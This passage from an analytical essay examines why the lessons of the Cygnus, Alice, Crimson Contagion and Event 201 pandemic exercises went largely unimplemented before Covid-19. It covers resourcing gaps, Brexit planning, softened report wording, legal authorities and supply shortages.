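| Review of the 2011 influenza strategy | Cygnus report | Unfinished |
| Concept of operations | Cygnus report | Paused |
| Keeping non-essential workers at home | Ministers, February 2017 | Left out of the board's plan |
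| Planning for different kinds of pandemic | Ministers, February 2017 | Left out of the board's plan |
| More radical measures against transmission | Ministers, February 2017 | Left out of the board's plan |

The board was soon short of people. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, warned the National Security Adviser of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". All the work was originally due by early 2018. In April 2018 Hunt and David Lidington, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, wrote to the subcommittee's members that much had been achieved and more remained to be done, and promised another update in early 2019. The subcommittee, to which the board reported, never met again after February 2017.

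The board also did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Officials then wrote that they needed to "re-invigorate" it. It next met on 23 January 2020, about three weeks after the first public reports from Wuhan.

Matt Hancock was Health Secretary throughout this gap. He told the Inquiry that he had known about Cygnus and the board, and that the board's existence had reassured him because "there was a structure, a resourced structure to make it happen". Both parts of this were doubtful, since Hammond had complained about resources a year before Hancock took office, and the board stopped meeting four months after he arrived. The mistake is easy to make, because a new minister inherits many boards and each suggests that somebody is dealing with a problem. Hancock could have checked in a few minutes by asking when the board had last met and which of its tasks were finished.

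Officials in Wales seem to have decided to do nothing until the board in London revised the 2011 strategy, which it never did. The Scottish board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019. Northern Ireland had no government from 2017 to 2020, and an internal email of November 2019 described its civil contingencies unit as "not fit for purpose" after years without investment.

### Planning for a no-deal Brexit

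Officials in all four nations attributed these gaps mainly to preparations for Britain's possible exit from the European Union without an agreement. From 2018, the government ran these preparations in a programme called Operation Yellowhammer. In January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told its minister, Oliver Dowden, that it was giving priority to no-deal planning and had paused everything else except a few essential activities. The paused work included the concept of operations, the first recommendation of Cygnus. A government analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes this work as the priority for the next year of pandemic planning and records that officials paused it for Yellowhammer.

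Dowden defended the decision, saying that Yellowhammer had left the country "match fit" for Covid-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic response. Michael Gove, who also served in the Cabinet Office during the preparations, agreed. Other evidence partly supports them. No-deal planning taught officials a lot about supply chains, brought them closer to industry, and increased stocks of critical medicines. And if those ships and lorries had stopped at Dover in 2019, the government would also have looked foolish for keeping its emergency planners on influenza.

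Still, Dowden and Gove had an interest in showing that the effort had been worthwhile. Staff moved from Brexit work in March 2020 could not make up for the plans Cygnus had found missing, such as one for care homes. The effort mostly added general capacity and supplies, at the expense of specific plans that had to be ready beforehand. Nobody seems to have measured whether the gains outweighed the losses, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

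Yellowhammer also doesn't explain the earlier delays well. The board had missed its first deadline by spring 2018, and Hammond told it that November that no-deal work had grown sharply over the previous few months. The Inquiry concluded that the board would have finished late even without Yellowhammer. By one official's count, the Cabinet Office had shifted staff between competing emergencies at least 32 times since 2009, so a plan that needed several years without such disruption was unlikely to get them.

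### Fourteen unfinished lessons

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in its section on "A lack of action", counted 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons as incomplete in June 2020. The figure comes from the government's own analysis, which the Inquiry published. Officials reviewed each lesson and found that the government had fully addressed eight and partly addressed six, with work on the other eight still under way. This was several months into the pandemic, so the position in January 2020 was very unlikely to have been better. In Scotland's separate tally, eight of the 22 lessons were unfinished, including those on fitting protective masks and expanding social care.

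On 20 October 2020, four months after that analysis, the government told Parliament that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and had "acted on each", in a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). The accompanying paper, *Annex A* (2020), says slightly more cautiously that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". Both statements are probably true, since somebody had done something about every lesson and "taken forward" means no more than that. But a reader would naturally have understood them to mean that the work was complete, and officials already had a table showing that most of it wasn't.

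An MP then asked when and how the government had implemented each recommendation. The answer, also on Parallel Parliament, repeated that the government had acted on all of them and listed general activities such as drafting legislation and improving health and care plans. The Inquiry later criticised official jargon and euphemism that disguised unfinished tasks, and the phrase "taken forward" is a good example.

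Even the eight lessons rated "fully addressed", the best category, may not have been learned, because the rating did not mean that anyone had tested the fixes.

The draft legislation was used in a real pandemic, and it helped at least with speed. After Cygnus, the Department of Health and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat led work across government on a free-standing Pandemic Flu Bill. When Covid-19 came, ministers adapted it into the Coronavirus Act 2020. A government paper from that period, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, shows that ministers were aiming for Royal Assent by 31 March, before the expected peak. Drafting a complicated emergency law from scratch in those weeks would have been much harder.

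Officials also completed some smaller tasks after Cygnus. According to progress notes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they reviewed all of the government's "sleeping" research contracts, which scientists can start as soon as a pandemic begins. One was for rapid telephone surveys on how the public was receiving official messages. Surveys like these bear directly on the guesswork about public reactions. The government committed only about £3.8 million to nine sleeping contracts from 2009 to January 2020, or some £380,000 a year.

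The finished work was mostly what Whitehall could do on paper, and it was not the work on which most lives depended. A few civil servants and lawyers could write a bill or review a contract at little expense and without anyone else's permission. Expanding social care, however, required private companies, councils, extra workers and money that would sit unused in most years.

### What the exercise could not show

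Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of its scenario, when the virus was already widespread. Officials in the scenario had closed the scheme for studying the first few hundred British cases on 19 September and stopped giving preventive drugs to patients' households a week later. The players therefore never had to decide whether to close a border, trace contacts or try to stop the outbreak. The government's advice in the scenario was to keep schools open and public transport running as normally as possible. The exercise practised coping with a very large number of sick people and did not test ways to reduce that number.

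Assuming influenza also meant assuming that a treatment would be available. Britain had a stockpile of antiviral drugs, and the scenario's designers expected them to help, so they lowered the death rate among the sick from the worst-case 2.5 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The players argued about how to ration the drugs. In early 2020, no equivalent drug existed for the new coronavirus, so there was no stockpile to ration.

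The government has used these limits in its defence. *UK pandemic preparedness* and its *Annex A* both state that Cygnus was not designed to consider other pandemics or ways of preventing widespread transmission. This is accurate and a fair comment on the exercise, but it does not excuse the planning that followed. The ministers who met in February 2017 had noticed both omissions and asked officials to look at different kinds of pandemic and stronger measures against transmission, but the board's plan covered neither.

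The Inquiry found that none of the four nations had ever rehearsed an epidemic or pandemic of a new infectious disease, so nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Organisers rarely asked what would happen if the disease behaved differently, and they involved too few of the people who would carry out the response. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus, and voluntary organisations had little part in the exercises generally. The Inquiry has since recommended exercises that start from the first outbreak, and Britain held Exercise Pegasus in 2025.

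The Inquiry also criticises the exercises for ignoring health inequalities. The experts Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot reviewed the papers of 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. This is a little too sweeping for Cygnus, since Public Health England quoted a participant who feared that hundreds of vulnerable people would go without help because nobody had identified them, and it suggested that local groups share information about them. But Public Health England did not ask which groups were more likely to die, and none of the exercise's eight objectives dealt with that question.

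### Exercise Alice and the missing quarantine paper

An exercise held eight months before Cygnus had covered some of what Cygnus left out. After Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease, spread through South Korea in 2015, the Chief Medical Officer for England, Sally Davies, commissioned a one-day tabletop exercise on how the health service would cope with a similar outbreak, as Davies (2016) explained in her letter of invitation. It took place in London on 15 February 2016, and Public Health England reported on it in *Exercise Alice* (2016).

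The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants wanted to know how South Korea had managed. It had quarantined about 17,000 people and checked travellers' temperatures at the border. The group discussed whether Britain should ask contacts to isolate or force them to, whether it had the legal right to restrict their movement, and whether it could house them in hotels. Someone suggested, as a practical compromise, asking people to stay at home and having a specialist contact them every day.

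The exercise ended with 12 actions. Several look uncomfortably apt now, such as plans for expanding laboratory testing and for taking samples in the community, and a "live tool" for collecting data from contacts. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released a table of the actions, which also includes a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak that was to consider screening at British ports of entry. Another action was to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different kinds of contact.

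The Department of Health, which had commissioned Alice, was supposed to assign these actions to people but never did. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that officials had partly carried out some of them. The briefing on South Korea and the quarantine plan were among those they did not complete. A member of the public later asked, under the Freedom of Information Act, what had become of each action. UKHSA (2023), the agency that had taken over Public Health England's infectious disease work, replied that it held only some of the information.

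On 29 September 2016, three weeks before Cygnus, the department's board also recognised that there would be "significant issues" if it had to trace or quarantine thousands of people. The department paused a project on East Asian quarantine methods in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise", and it was still paused in 2020.

Alice should not be treated as a rehearsal for Covid-19. A discussion of 50 cases cannot show that a country could quarantine tens of thousands of people, and the participants had not set out to plan for a pandemic. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, said that for diseases of this kind "large scale" meant a few hundred cases, and that his agency had never planned to carry out mass testing. Finishing all 12 actions would not have given Britain the laboratories that South Korea built up after its own outbreak. No exercise report can settle whether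 Britain could have contained the new virus with the same methods.

The two missing papers would still have been useful. A few officials could have written both within months, and they had nearly four years. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that understanding the Asian response better, earlier in its planning, might have let it start building testing systems sooner. Ministers who had to decide about quarantine in early 2020 had no costed comparison of the options, although specialists had asked for one in 2016. Nobody in the department or in Public Health England combined the results of Alice and Cygnus and asked how Britain would slow a new disease that spread as widely as influenza.

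### Who could read the reports

The government did not intend to publish the Cygnus report, according to *Annex A*, but it meant more people to see it than seem to have done so. The distribution list named every local resilience forum, and officials planned to put the report on ResilienceDirect, a restricted website for emergency planners. The headline in Peters, that the exercise was "kept secret" from local government, may therefore be too strong for some forums, if they were sent the report and read it. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, received the report only in 2020, after another body took legal action.

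Exercise Alice was less well known. City A.M.'s *Government ran secret coronavirus outbreak exercise five years ago* reports that Public Health England had refused to release details on grounds of national security. The exercise became public after a hospital consultant, Moosa Qureshi, made a freedom of information request. The association told the Inquiry that it first heard of Alice in autumn 2022. No council had taken part, and nobody had shared the results with local government.

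Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". He had an interest in saying so, because it moves responsibility from councils to ministers, but the claim is plausible. People told to stay at home for two weeks need food and medicine, and local services would have had to arrange much of this.

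The secrecy probably did more damage in social care. The Cygnus report showed that the NHS was counting on care homes to take its patients, that officials did not know how many places there were, and that private companies controlled much of the supply. The Inquiry found that private care-home providers could neither learn from the report nor help discuss how to improve the system. Some people in the sector must have known the outline, since its representatives attended Exercise Cygnet, a preparatory discussion of the same plan in August 2016. But a company running a dozen homes would have needed the details to work out how many patients it might have to accept, where it could isolate them, and who would supply its staff with protective equipment.

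Officials may have kept the report confidential because they feared alarming headlines. It discussed which patients might go without treatment, whether communities would accept mass burials, and how to guard pharmacies against disorder. Officials could have removed those passages and circulated the rest. When the government published the report in 2020, it left all three subjects in and blacked out mainly names and places. Keeping the subject quiet also went against the report's own advice. Public Health England quoted the principle in the 2011 influenza strategy that people accept difficult decisions more readily when officials have made them openly, and one of the four key learning outcomes was that nobody knew how the public would react.

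## Crimson Contagion in 2019 and Covid-19 in the United States

American officials had much less time than the British to act on their exercise. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished Crimson Contagion on 16 August 2019, and the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19 just over five months later, on 20 January 2020. The exercise imagined a respiratory virus that air travellers carried from China to America, and many of the problems its players faced recurred in the real pandemic. The New York Times reported this in an article that also appeared in Pulse Uganda as *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. "Unheeded" fairly describes some of the findings. Counting from August 2019, officials had no time to act on the others, but several of the worst gaps were much older than that.

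### Four days in August

HHS created the exercise series because the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had shown that the country needed to prepare better for emergencies in which FEMA was not in charge. After two tabletop exercises and a seminar, the functional exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. Nineteen federal departments and agencies took part, along with 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. They opened over 35 operations centres.

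In the scenario, tourists fell ill in China with a new H7N9 bird flu and flew home, and doctors in Chicago were the first to detect the virus in America. Forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. American deaths from Covid-19 passed 586,000 in May 2021. The scenario included two defences that did not exist for Covid-19, one class of antiviral drugs that worked against the virus and a government stockpile of older H7N9 vaccine that could serve as a first, "priming" dose.

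Play in Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when the WHO had already declared a pandemic. Counted from 20 January, day 47 of Covid-19 was 7 March 2020. The players therefore did not practise the first seven weeks, when officials had to decide how seriously to take a few imported cases. Some of the worst American failures in the Covid-19 response happened in those weeks. Officials in the exercise could map confirmed cases by state, but in February 2020 test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent to state laboratories turned out to be faulty, and for most of the month few laboratories could test for the virus.

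*He Could Have Seen What Was Coming* (2020), by Lipton, Sanger and colleagues, reported that a week after the first American case of Covid-19, Carter Mecher, a doctor at the Department of Veterans Affairs, was urging senior health officials to prepare for drastic measures such as closing colleges and universities. By their account, President Trump took his first aggressive action six weeks later, at almost exactly the point in the outbreak where play began in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

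Those who hesitated should not be judged too harshly. In KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus Until It Was Too Late*, scientists said they would have wanted a more aggressive response if they had known how easily the virus spread before people had symptoms. One expert asked what the public would have done if told to close the country "because of three or four cases". An exercise that started on day one would have forced officials to face that question.

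### Two versions of the report

HHS wrote up the exercise twice. The first version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, was an October 2019 draft marked "do not distribute". It had no recommendations, and the page for a letter from Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary in charge of preparedness, held only the words "to be published". The final version, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), has the same scenario and largely the same findings. It adds recommendations and a letter from Kadlec dated 9 December 2019, about three weeks before the first public reports from Wuhan. The cover date is January 2020, so anyone who waited for the recommendations had no time to act on them before the outbreak.

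Officials softened some of the report's wording. In October, HHS wrote that the supply chain "cannot" meet demand in a global pandemic. Officials changed this to "may not" in the final summary but left "cannot" in the body of the report. They had called the information CDC gave the states "insufficient", but in one heading they now wrote that it "did not align with state expectations". They also added footnotes attributing part of the trouble to the artificial conditions of the exercise, in which, for instance, CDC had not used all its normal systems for sharing information. This explanation is fair, but it also makes CDC look better.

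Other changes made the findings harsher. The finding that "some states" did not understand how the government would distribute its stockpiles was changed to "the majority", because nearly all of the 12 states confirmed the problem at a meeting after the exercise, though only three had raised it during play. In October, officials wrote that unnamed parts of HHS had sent companies a document with incorrect information. In the final version, Kadlec's office said its own information centre had sent it.

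### Who was in charge

Under federal plans from 2017 and 2018, HHS was to lead the response to an influenza pandemic with FEMA's support. Senior officials had confirmed this in an earlier 90-minute tabletop exercise and again at the seminar in May. But in the August exercise, some participants thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only on health and FEMA led on everything else. Participants ended up following the second arrangement. Officials had also agreed beforehand to send only one briefing for senior leaders, but HHS sent one to the National Security Council on the first day and FEMA sent another, with some different information, on the second.

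HHS was also supposed to lead the response but lacked the means to do so. A 2016 presidential directive allowed departments other than Homeland Security to lead in unusual emergencies, but gave them no way to assign tasks to other departments or pay for the work. A 2003 directive still named the secretary of homeland security as leader. Under the Economy Act of 1932, HHS could pay other agencies for help if it had the money. FEMA's disaster funding comes through the Stafford Act, whose definition of a "major disaster" does not explicitly include pandemics, and participants in the exercise could not decide whether the president could use the act. HHS found only one precedent for a disease, the emergency declarations for New York and New Jersey over West Nile virus in 2000, and considered a nationwide declaration unlikely.

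On 13 March 2020 Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, and within about a month he had approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states. Existing law was enough once the president chose to use it, and government lawyers could probably have established that in the autumn of 2019.

There was, however, real confusion about who led the response. Alex Azar, the secretary of HHS, chaired the White House's coronavirus task force from late January. Vice-President Mike Pence replaced him a month later, and in March FEMA took over from HHS in coordinating the response. The move to FEMA may well have been sensible, since it had far more experience running large operations, but the agencies had to make the change in the middle of the emergency.

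### Ten billion dollars

On the third day, at an online meeting of a National Security Council group, agencies estimated that making a vaccine would cost $6.2 billion. In October, HHS added $2 billion for antiviral drugs and $1 billion for supplies such as syringes and protective equipment, bringing the total to $9.2 billion. By December, Kadlec was writing that HHS would need more than $10 billion in new money "immediately" once scientists identified a new pandemic strain, and the final report recommended a contingency fund of that size. The government already had a Public Health Emergency Fund under a 1983 law, but Congress had rarely put money into it. HHS would have to ask Congress for an extra appropriation, which it warned can take two months or more to arrive.

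Congress acted much faster than HHS had feared. The White House asked for $2.5 billion on 24 February 2020, and Trump signed a law providing $8.3 billion on 6 March, 11 days later. But the White House had waited five weeks after the first American case before it asked. HHS was right to worry about delay, but most of it came from the administration rather than Congress.

The states also had funding problems. Illinois and Chicago wanted to redirect existing federal grants to the response. HHS and CDC agreed orally but not in writing, and without written approval nobody could spend the money. Colorado asked CDC a similar question and got no guidance.

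In the exercise, state officials also worried about paying for school closures, which Chicago's health department estimated would cost the city about $40 million a week. They were reluctant to follow CDC's advice on schools until they knew that Stafford Act funding had been approved. Governors were less cautious about money in the real outbreak. Ohio and several other states ordered their schools to close on 12 March, the day before Trump's declaration.

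### Essays about ventilators

HHS had no standard form for requesting supplies, so states wrote what HHS called "essay-style requests", and federal officials struggled to work out what the states wanted. Many requests got no acknowledgement, so states sent them again, and the duplicates caused further delays. Three offices used different systems to track vaccine, stockpiled supplies and everything else. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators so it could place them in hospitals before the expected surge. HHS refused, based on its own assessment of conditions in the state. The state had thought the ventilators were already set aside for it and had no plan for a refusal.

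In the spring of 2020, governors made similar complaints about the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. States bid against one another and the federal government for masks and ventilators. A better form would have shown sooner who needed ventilators, though it would not have produced more of them.

Information moved poorly between federal agencies and between those agencies and the states. FEMA and HHS used computer systems that could not exchange data, so staff copied requests and answers between them by hand. States could not tell from the titles which conference calls were meant for them. They expected CDC to send them its new guidance on protective equipment, but they had to know it existed and ask for it. HHS and CDC lacked contact details for many of the states' press officers.

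Federal officials asked some states for a live count of ventilators in use, which those states did not keep. On 29 March 2020, Pence wrote to hospital administrators asking for daily figures on tests, beds and supplies. The exercise had exposed the lack of such data seven months earlier.

In August, 24 of the 29 agencies invited to the online meeting joined it without serious technical trouble, and states found CDC's regular calls useful. But when whole offices tried to work from home, they had too few laptops, and their networks could not handle enough users at once.

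### Masks from abroad

HHS's best forecast was that the United States would lack the factories or raw materials to make enough of almost anything it needed in an influenza pandemic, including vaccines, drugs, syringes and N95 masks (which filter out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles). HHS also expected other countries to keep supplies for their own citizens, so imports would not fill the gap. In March 2020 American hospitals ran short of masks, and in April the American government restricted mask exports.

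The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first, but nobody at the exercise could work out whether it covered medical supplies in a pandemic. The final report is contradictory. In one chapter, officials listed the response to an influenza pandemic among the activities that count as national defence under the Act, but in another they wrote that the definition did not explicitly include health care resources. Trump invoked the Act on 18 March 2020 and used it to order ventilators from General Motors nine days later. As with the Stafford Act, someone could have resolved the legal doubt months earlier through desk work.

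The final report assigns most of its recommendations to an agency, but not the five under its main finding on shortages, such as promoting the growth of domestic industry. Elsewhere, officials did suggest that HHS "consider authorizing the development of a legislative proposal" on domestic manufacturing, but that is still several steps away from producing masks. None of the recommendations has a deadline, which a corrective action strictly requires.

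### What five months allowed

The British guidance's rules of thumb for how long fixes take give a rough way to sort these gaps. The times below are judgements, and they may be too short where two federal agencies have to agree.

| Gap found in August 2019 | Likely time to fix | Possible by January 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| No standard form for requesting supplies | Weeks, since FEMA already had a form | Yes |
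| Confusing conference calls and missing contacts | Weeks | Yes |
| No written rules for redirecting grants | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Doubts about the Stafford Act and the Defense Production Act | Weeks, for a legal opinion | Yes |
| Disagreement about whether HHS or FEMA leads | Months | On paper, probably |
| Too few laptops and network connections | Months to a year | Partly |
| Separate computer systems at HHS and FEMA | A year or more | No, but HHS staff could have had access to FEMA's |
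| No emergency fund | At least one budget cycle | No |
| No plans in some states for rationing care | A year or more | No |
| Too little domestic manufacturing | Years | No |

About half of these gaps were small enough to close in time. Officials could have started on them before the final report, because players had discussed what went wrong in debriefs straight after the exercise. If officials left one of these smaller gaps open until January 2020, the warning about it went unheeded. But closing all of them would still have left hospitals short of masks. The most useful emergency measure would have been to buy more masks in the autumn of 2019, when they were cheap and plentiful, though it is unclear whether HHS could have found the money.

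The federal government did do some pandemic preparation in late 2019. In September, Trump signed an executive order on modernising influenza vaccines, which HHS cited in its final report as the reason to estimate the cost of expanding domestic vaccine production. The exercise probably did little to shape the order, which came only about a month later, and a cost estimate for influenza vaccine was of little use against a coronavirus. Congress was also considering a spending bill that, HHS wrote in an October draft of the report, would put close to $1.1 billion into the Public Health Emergency Fund. Officials thought even that would not be enough for a severe pandemic, and they dropped the passage about the bill from the final version.

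The government was also cutting back on virus detection abroad. PREDICT, a programme that trained scientists in China and other countries to identify viruses that might cause pandemics, stopped its field work in September 2019 when the money ran out. The Bulwark, an opinion site, included the programme's end in its list of missed warnings. It suggests the administration gave little weight to the risk of a pandemic, although PREDICT was unrelated to Crimson Contagion and more field work would not have supplied hospitals.

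Officials later defended the exercise by saying it had informed the response to Covid-19. This is partly believable. In August, players had drafted a list of the decisions that leaders would face, including national declarations and use of the Defense Production Act. Managers from HHS and FEMA had met every day and sketched how their headquarters would work together, and they surely found it easier to do so again in March. But closer working relationships do not by themselves close any of the gaps in the table. The defence would be stronger if officials had named a fix that was finished before January.

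### Older warnings

Some of these gaps could not have been closed in the five months after August 2019, but an exercise had exposed similar ones 18 years earlier. In June 2001, former officials and others met at Andrews Air Force Base for Dark Winter, in which former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack. The players quickly ran short of vaccine, hospitals had no surge capacity, and federal and state leaders disagreed about who could order what. After the real attacks later that year, the government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, which solved the shortage for that disease but did not address the wider lack of manufacturing capacity.

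The 2009 influenza pandemic was a real test of the same system. Much of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. The stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 masks, and the government never fully replaced them.

In 2009, the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body, published guidance that HHS had requested on crisis standards of care, the rules for deciding who gets treatment when hospitals cannot treat everyone. It published a fuller framework in 2012. Yet HHS found during Crimson Contagion that some states and localities still had no plans for such standards. On the first day, an HHS regional office asked headquarters for help with crisis standards of care on behalf of the New England states, and it had received no answer by the end of the exercise.

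The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which later helped to organise Event 201, ran the Clade X exercise in May 2018, 15 months before Crimson Contagion. Former officials played the president's advisers during a fictional pandemic in which an engineered virus killed 150 million people. The organisers recommended, among other things, that the country develop the ability to make vaccines for new diseases in months and plan how to use all its health care resources in a catastrophe.

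History News Network has collected other warnings from the years of the Clinton administration, which adopted a policy on global disease surveillance, and the Bush administration, which was preparing a pandemic influenza plan in October 2005. Presidents of both parties therefore knew of the danger and acted on it, but their plans did not leave the country with enough factories or a funded emergency reserve. By 2019, the delay in fixing the manufacturing shortage had lasted at least ten years counting from 2009, and more than 18 counting from Dark Winter, so it would be unfair to blame the officials who recorded the problem again that year.

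### An agency's report on itself

Officials finished the draft HHS report in October 2019 and Kadlec dated his letter in early December, so hindsight cannot have coloured either. It could have coloured the testimony and inquiries that followed Katrina and, in Britain, Covid-19. The HHS evaluators also worked from logs and players' comments, and compared what people did with what the plans required. The HHS reports are therefore good evidence that the agencies were confused and of what confused them.

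The report is weaker evidence about causes. Kadlec directed the exercise, and his office wrote the report, which mainly concluded that his department needed more money and authority. That may be true, but most agencies blame their problems on the same things. Two of the claims that best supported HHS's case, that a nationwide Stafford Act declaration was unlikely and that Congress would be slow, also turned out to be among the least accurate. The report dates from January 2020, so it couldn't show what officials did next. That takes an outside auditor such as the Government Accountability Office, which later reviewed federal biological exercises as a group.

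HHS meant the final report for its partners in state and local government and in industry, but its handling instructions restricted it to people with a "need-to-know" and required them to lock it away when unattended. A member of the public requested it on 4 May 2020 under the Freedom of Information Act, and HHS released all 73 pages that September. Near the end, in a list of recommendations about closing schools, officials had suggested that future exercises examine "the political aspects involved in managing pandemics".

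## Event 201 in 2019, an exercise that bound nobody

HHS could order its own agencies to fix the problems that Crimson Contagion exposed, but nobody had that power after Event 201, held two months later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university research centre, hosted it with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Event 201 became famous because of Covid-19, but it is the weakest of the four examples of an ignored warning.

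### A morning at the Pierre hotel

Event 201 was a three-and-a-half-hour tabletop exercise held on 18 October 2019 in a New York hotel, before nearly 130 invited guests. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, paid for it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201*. Eric Toner, who led the project, told the medical news site Contagion that such an exercise takes more than a year to plan and costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars" (*Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, 2019).

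The 15 players, none of them a serving minister or legislator, formed an imaginary international board that could recommend measures but not order them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) lists managers from Lufthansa, Marriott and Johnson & Johnson, the head of the UPS Foundation and an official of Singapore's central bank. George Gao ran China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Stephen Redd was a deputy director of its American counterpart. Jane Halton had run Australia's health and finance departments and chaired the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against emerging diseases.

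Toner wanted companies there because, as he told Contagion, the public sector may have the expertise but the private sector usually has the resources. The players watched mock news broadcasts, heard briefings from the centre's staff and discussed four topics in turn: medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests), trade and travel, finance, and communication with the public.

### A virus the players could not stop

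The fictional disease was called CAPS, for coronavirus acute pulmonary syndrome. The virus passed from bats to pigs and then to farmers in Brazil, before air travellers took it abroad. *CAPS* (Adalja and Warmbrod, 2019) describes the virus as related to the one behind SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, but easier for people with mild symptoms to pass on. No vaccine would be available in the first year. An invented HIV drug, "extranavir", helped the sick but did little to slow the spread.

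The exercise's numbers came from a model that Rivers (2019) described in *Event 201 Model* a week earlier. She placed between one and four infected travellers in each of 300 large cities and calculated each city's outbreak separately. Each infected person infected 1.7 others on average. Half of the infected became severely ill, and about 14 per cent of those died, for an overall death rate of 7 per cent.

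The exercise began three months into the simulated outbreak, with more than 500,000 cases. By the end of play there were more than 10 million. A closing video described the outbreak at 18 months, when 65 million people had died. World GDP had fallen by 11 per cent, according to *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?* from Freethink, which had a reporter in the room.

Toner told Gizmodo that nothing the players decided could have changed this outcome, and that this was realistic, because "whatever you do is not going to affect the outcome much" once a serious pandemic has started. Rivers had assumed that control measures would be inadequate. She also pointed out that her model left out changes in people's behaviour, which tend to slow real outbreaks. On the other hand, the exercise reported only severe cases, and only in the cities she had modelled. So the 65 million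 deaths illustrate how bad a pandemic could be, but they don't measure how well the players responded.

Toner's view was too gloomy, at least for Covid-19, because what governments did after the pandemic began mattered a great deal. South Korea recorded fewer than 1,000 deaths from the disease in 2020, while Britain, with a population only about a third larger, recorded more than 70,000.

### The seven recommendations

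On 6 November, Pearce (2019) reported in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap* that formal recommendations would follow within weeks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published them on 17 January 2020 in its *Call for Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020). This was a day short of three months after the exercise, just within the limit that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later proposed for governments. The recommendations and addressees in the table come from the full text, the Center's *Public-Private Cooperation for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* (2020).

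| Recommendation | Addressed to | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in advance how to use companies' logistics, distribution and media | Governments, international organisations, businesses | Mostly improvised; in late March FEMA began flying in protective equipment with private distributors |
| Enlarge international stockpiles of vaccines and drugs, and share them fairly | Industry, governments, international organisations | The WHO and its partners set up COVAX to share vaccines, but rich countries reserved most of the early doses |
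| Keep travel and trade going | Countries, international organisations, transport companies | Most governments restricted entry, and dozens restricted exports of medical supplies |
| Pay for faster development and manufacture of vaccines, drugs and tests | Governments | Done on a huge scale after the pandemic began; Britain started vaccinating on 8 December |
| Recognise what pandemics cost and press governments to prepare | Global business | Too late for this pandemic; airlines and many other firms needed rescue money |
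| Provide more emergency finance, with fewer restrictions | World Bank, International Monetary Fund, development banks, governments, foundations | The World Bank offered $12 billion in early March, but its pandemic insurance scheme paid nothing until April |
| Develop ways to counter false information | Governments, media companies, other employers | Large social media companies promised in March to promote official advice, but official advice on masks changed |

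None of the seven recommendations has a deadline or a named person or office responsible for the result, so they were appeals rather than corrective actions. The hosts suggested that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body that reports on readiness for health emergencies, could help monitor progress on the first.

Governments came closest to following the recommendations that needed mainly money, but only after the emergency had begun. They did much worse on stockpiles and trade, where countries had to agree beforehand to share things each would later want for itself. The hosts had warned that countries "may be reluctant to part with scarce medical resources". The vaccines were a success and did better than the scenario had assumed, but there is no reason to credit Event 201 for them.

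The advice on travel may also have been partly wrong. Amesh Adalja, one of the scholars who helped create the fictional virus, defended it in an interview for the WHO's journal, *Amesh Adalja* (2020). He said research showed that travel bans and border closures have only a limited effect on the spread of such a virus, and that politicians were responding to public pressure. But New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020 and recorded fewer than 30 deaths that year. New Zealand is an island country that had few cases and also imposed a strict lockdown, so its success doesn't prove that closing borders was right for Germany, but it does mean that a government could have good reasons to disregard this recommendation.

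### Persuading leaders and testing plans

Event 201 differs from the other three exercises mainly in its purpose. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion tested existing arrangements, and Pam's participants were trying to write a plan. No organisation brought a plan to the Pierre hotel for Event 201. The centre contrasts exercises like this one with those that test a specific organisation's protocols, and Toner told the publication Contagion that the centre's exercises were "primarily educational tools".

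Martin Knuchel, who ran Lufthansa's emergency management, was a player at Event 201. He discussed how the whole world should balance the risks and benefits of travel, which no airline manager can settle. A test of Lufthansa's own preparations could have found problems he had the power to fix. He told Freethink that all the airline's aircraft carried gloves and masks and that it trained crews to handle an infected passenger. A test could have put one of those crews on a mock flight with three coughing passengers. If the masks had run out halfway, Knuchel could have ordered more the next day.

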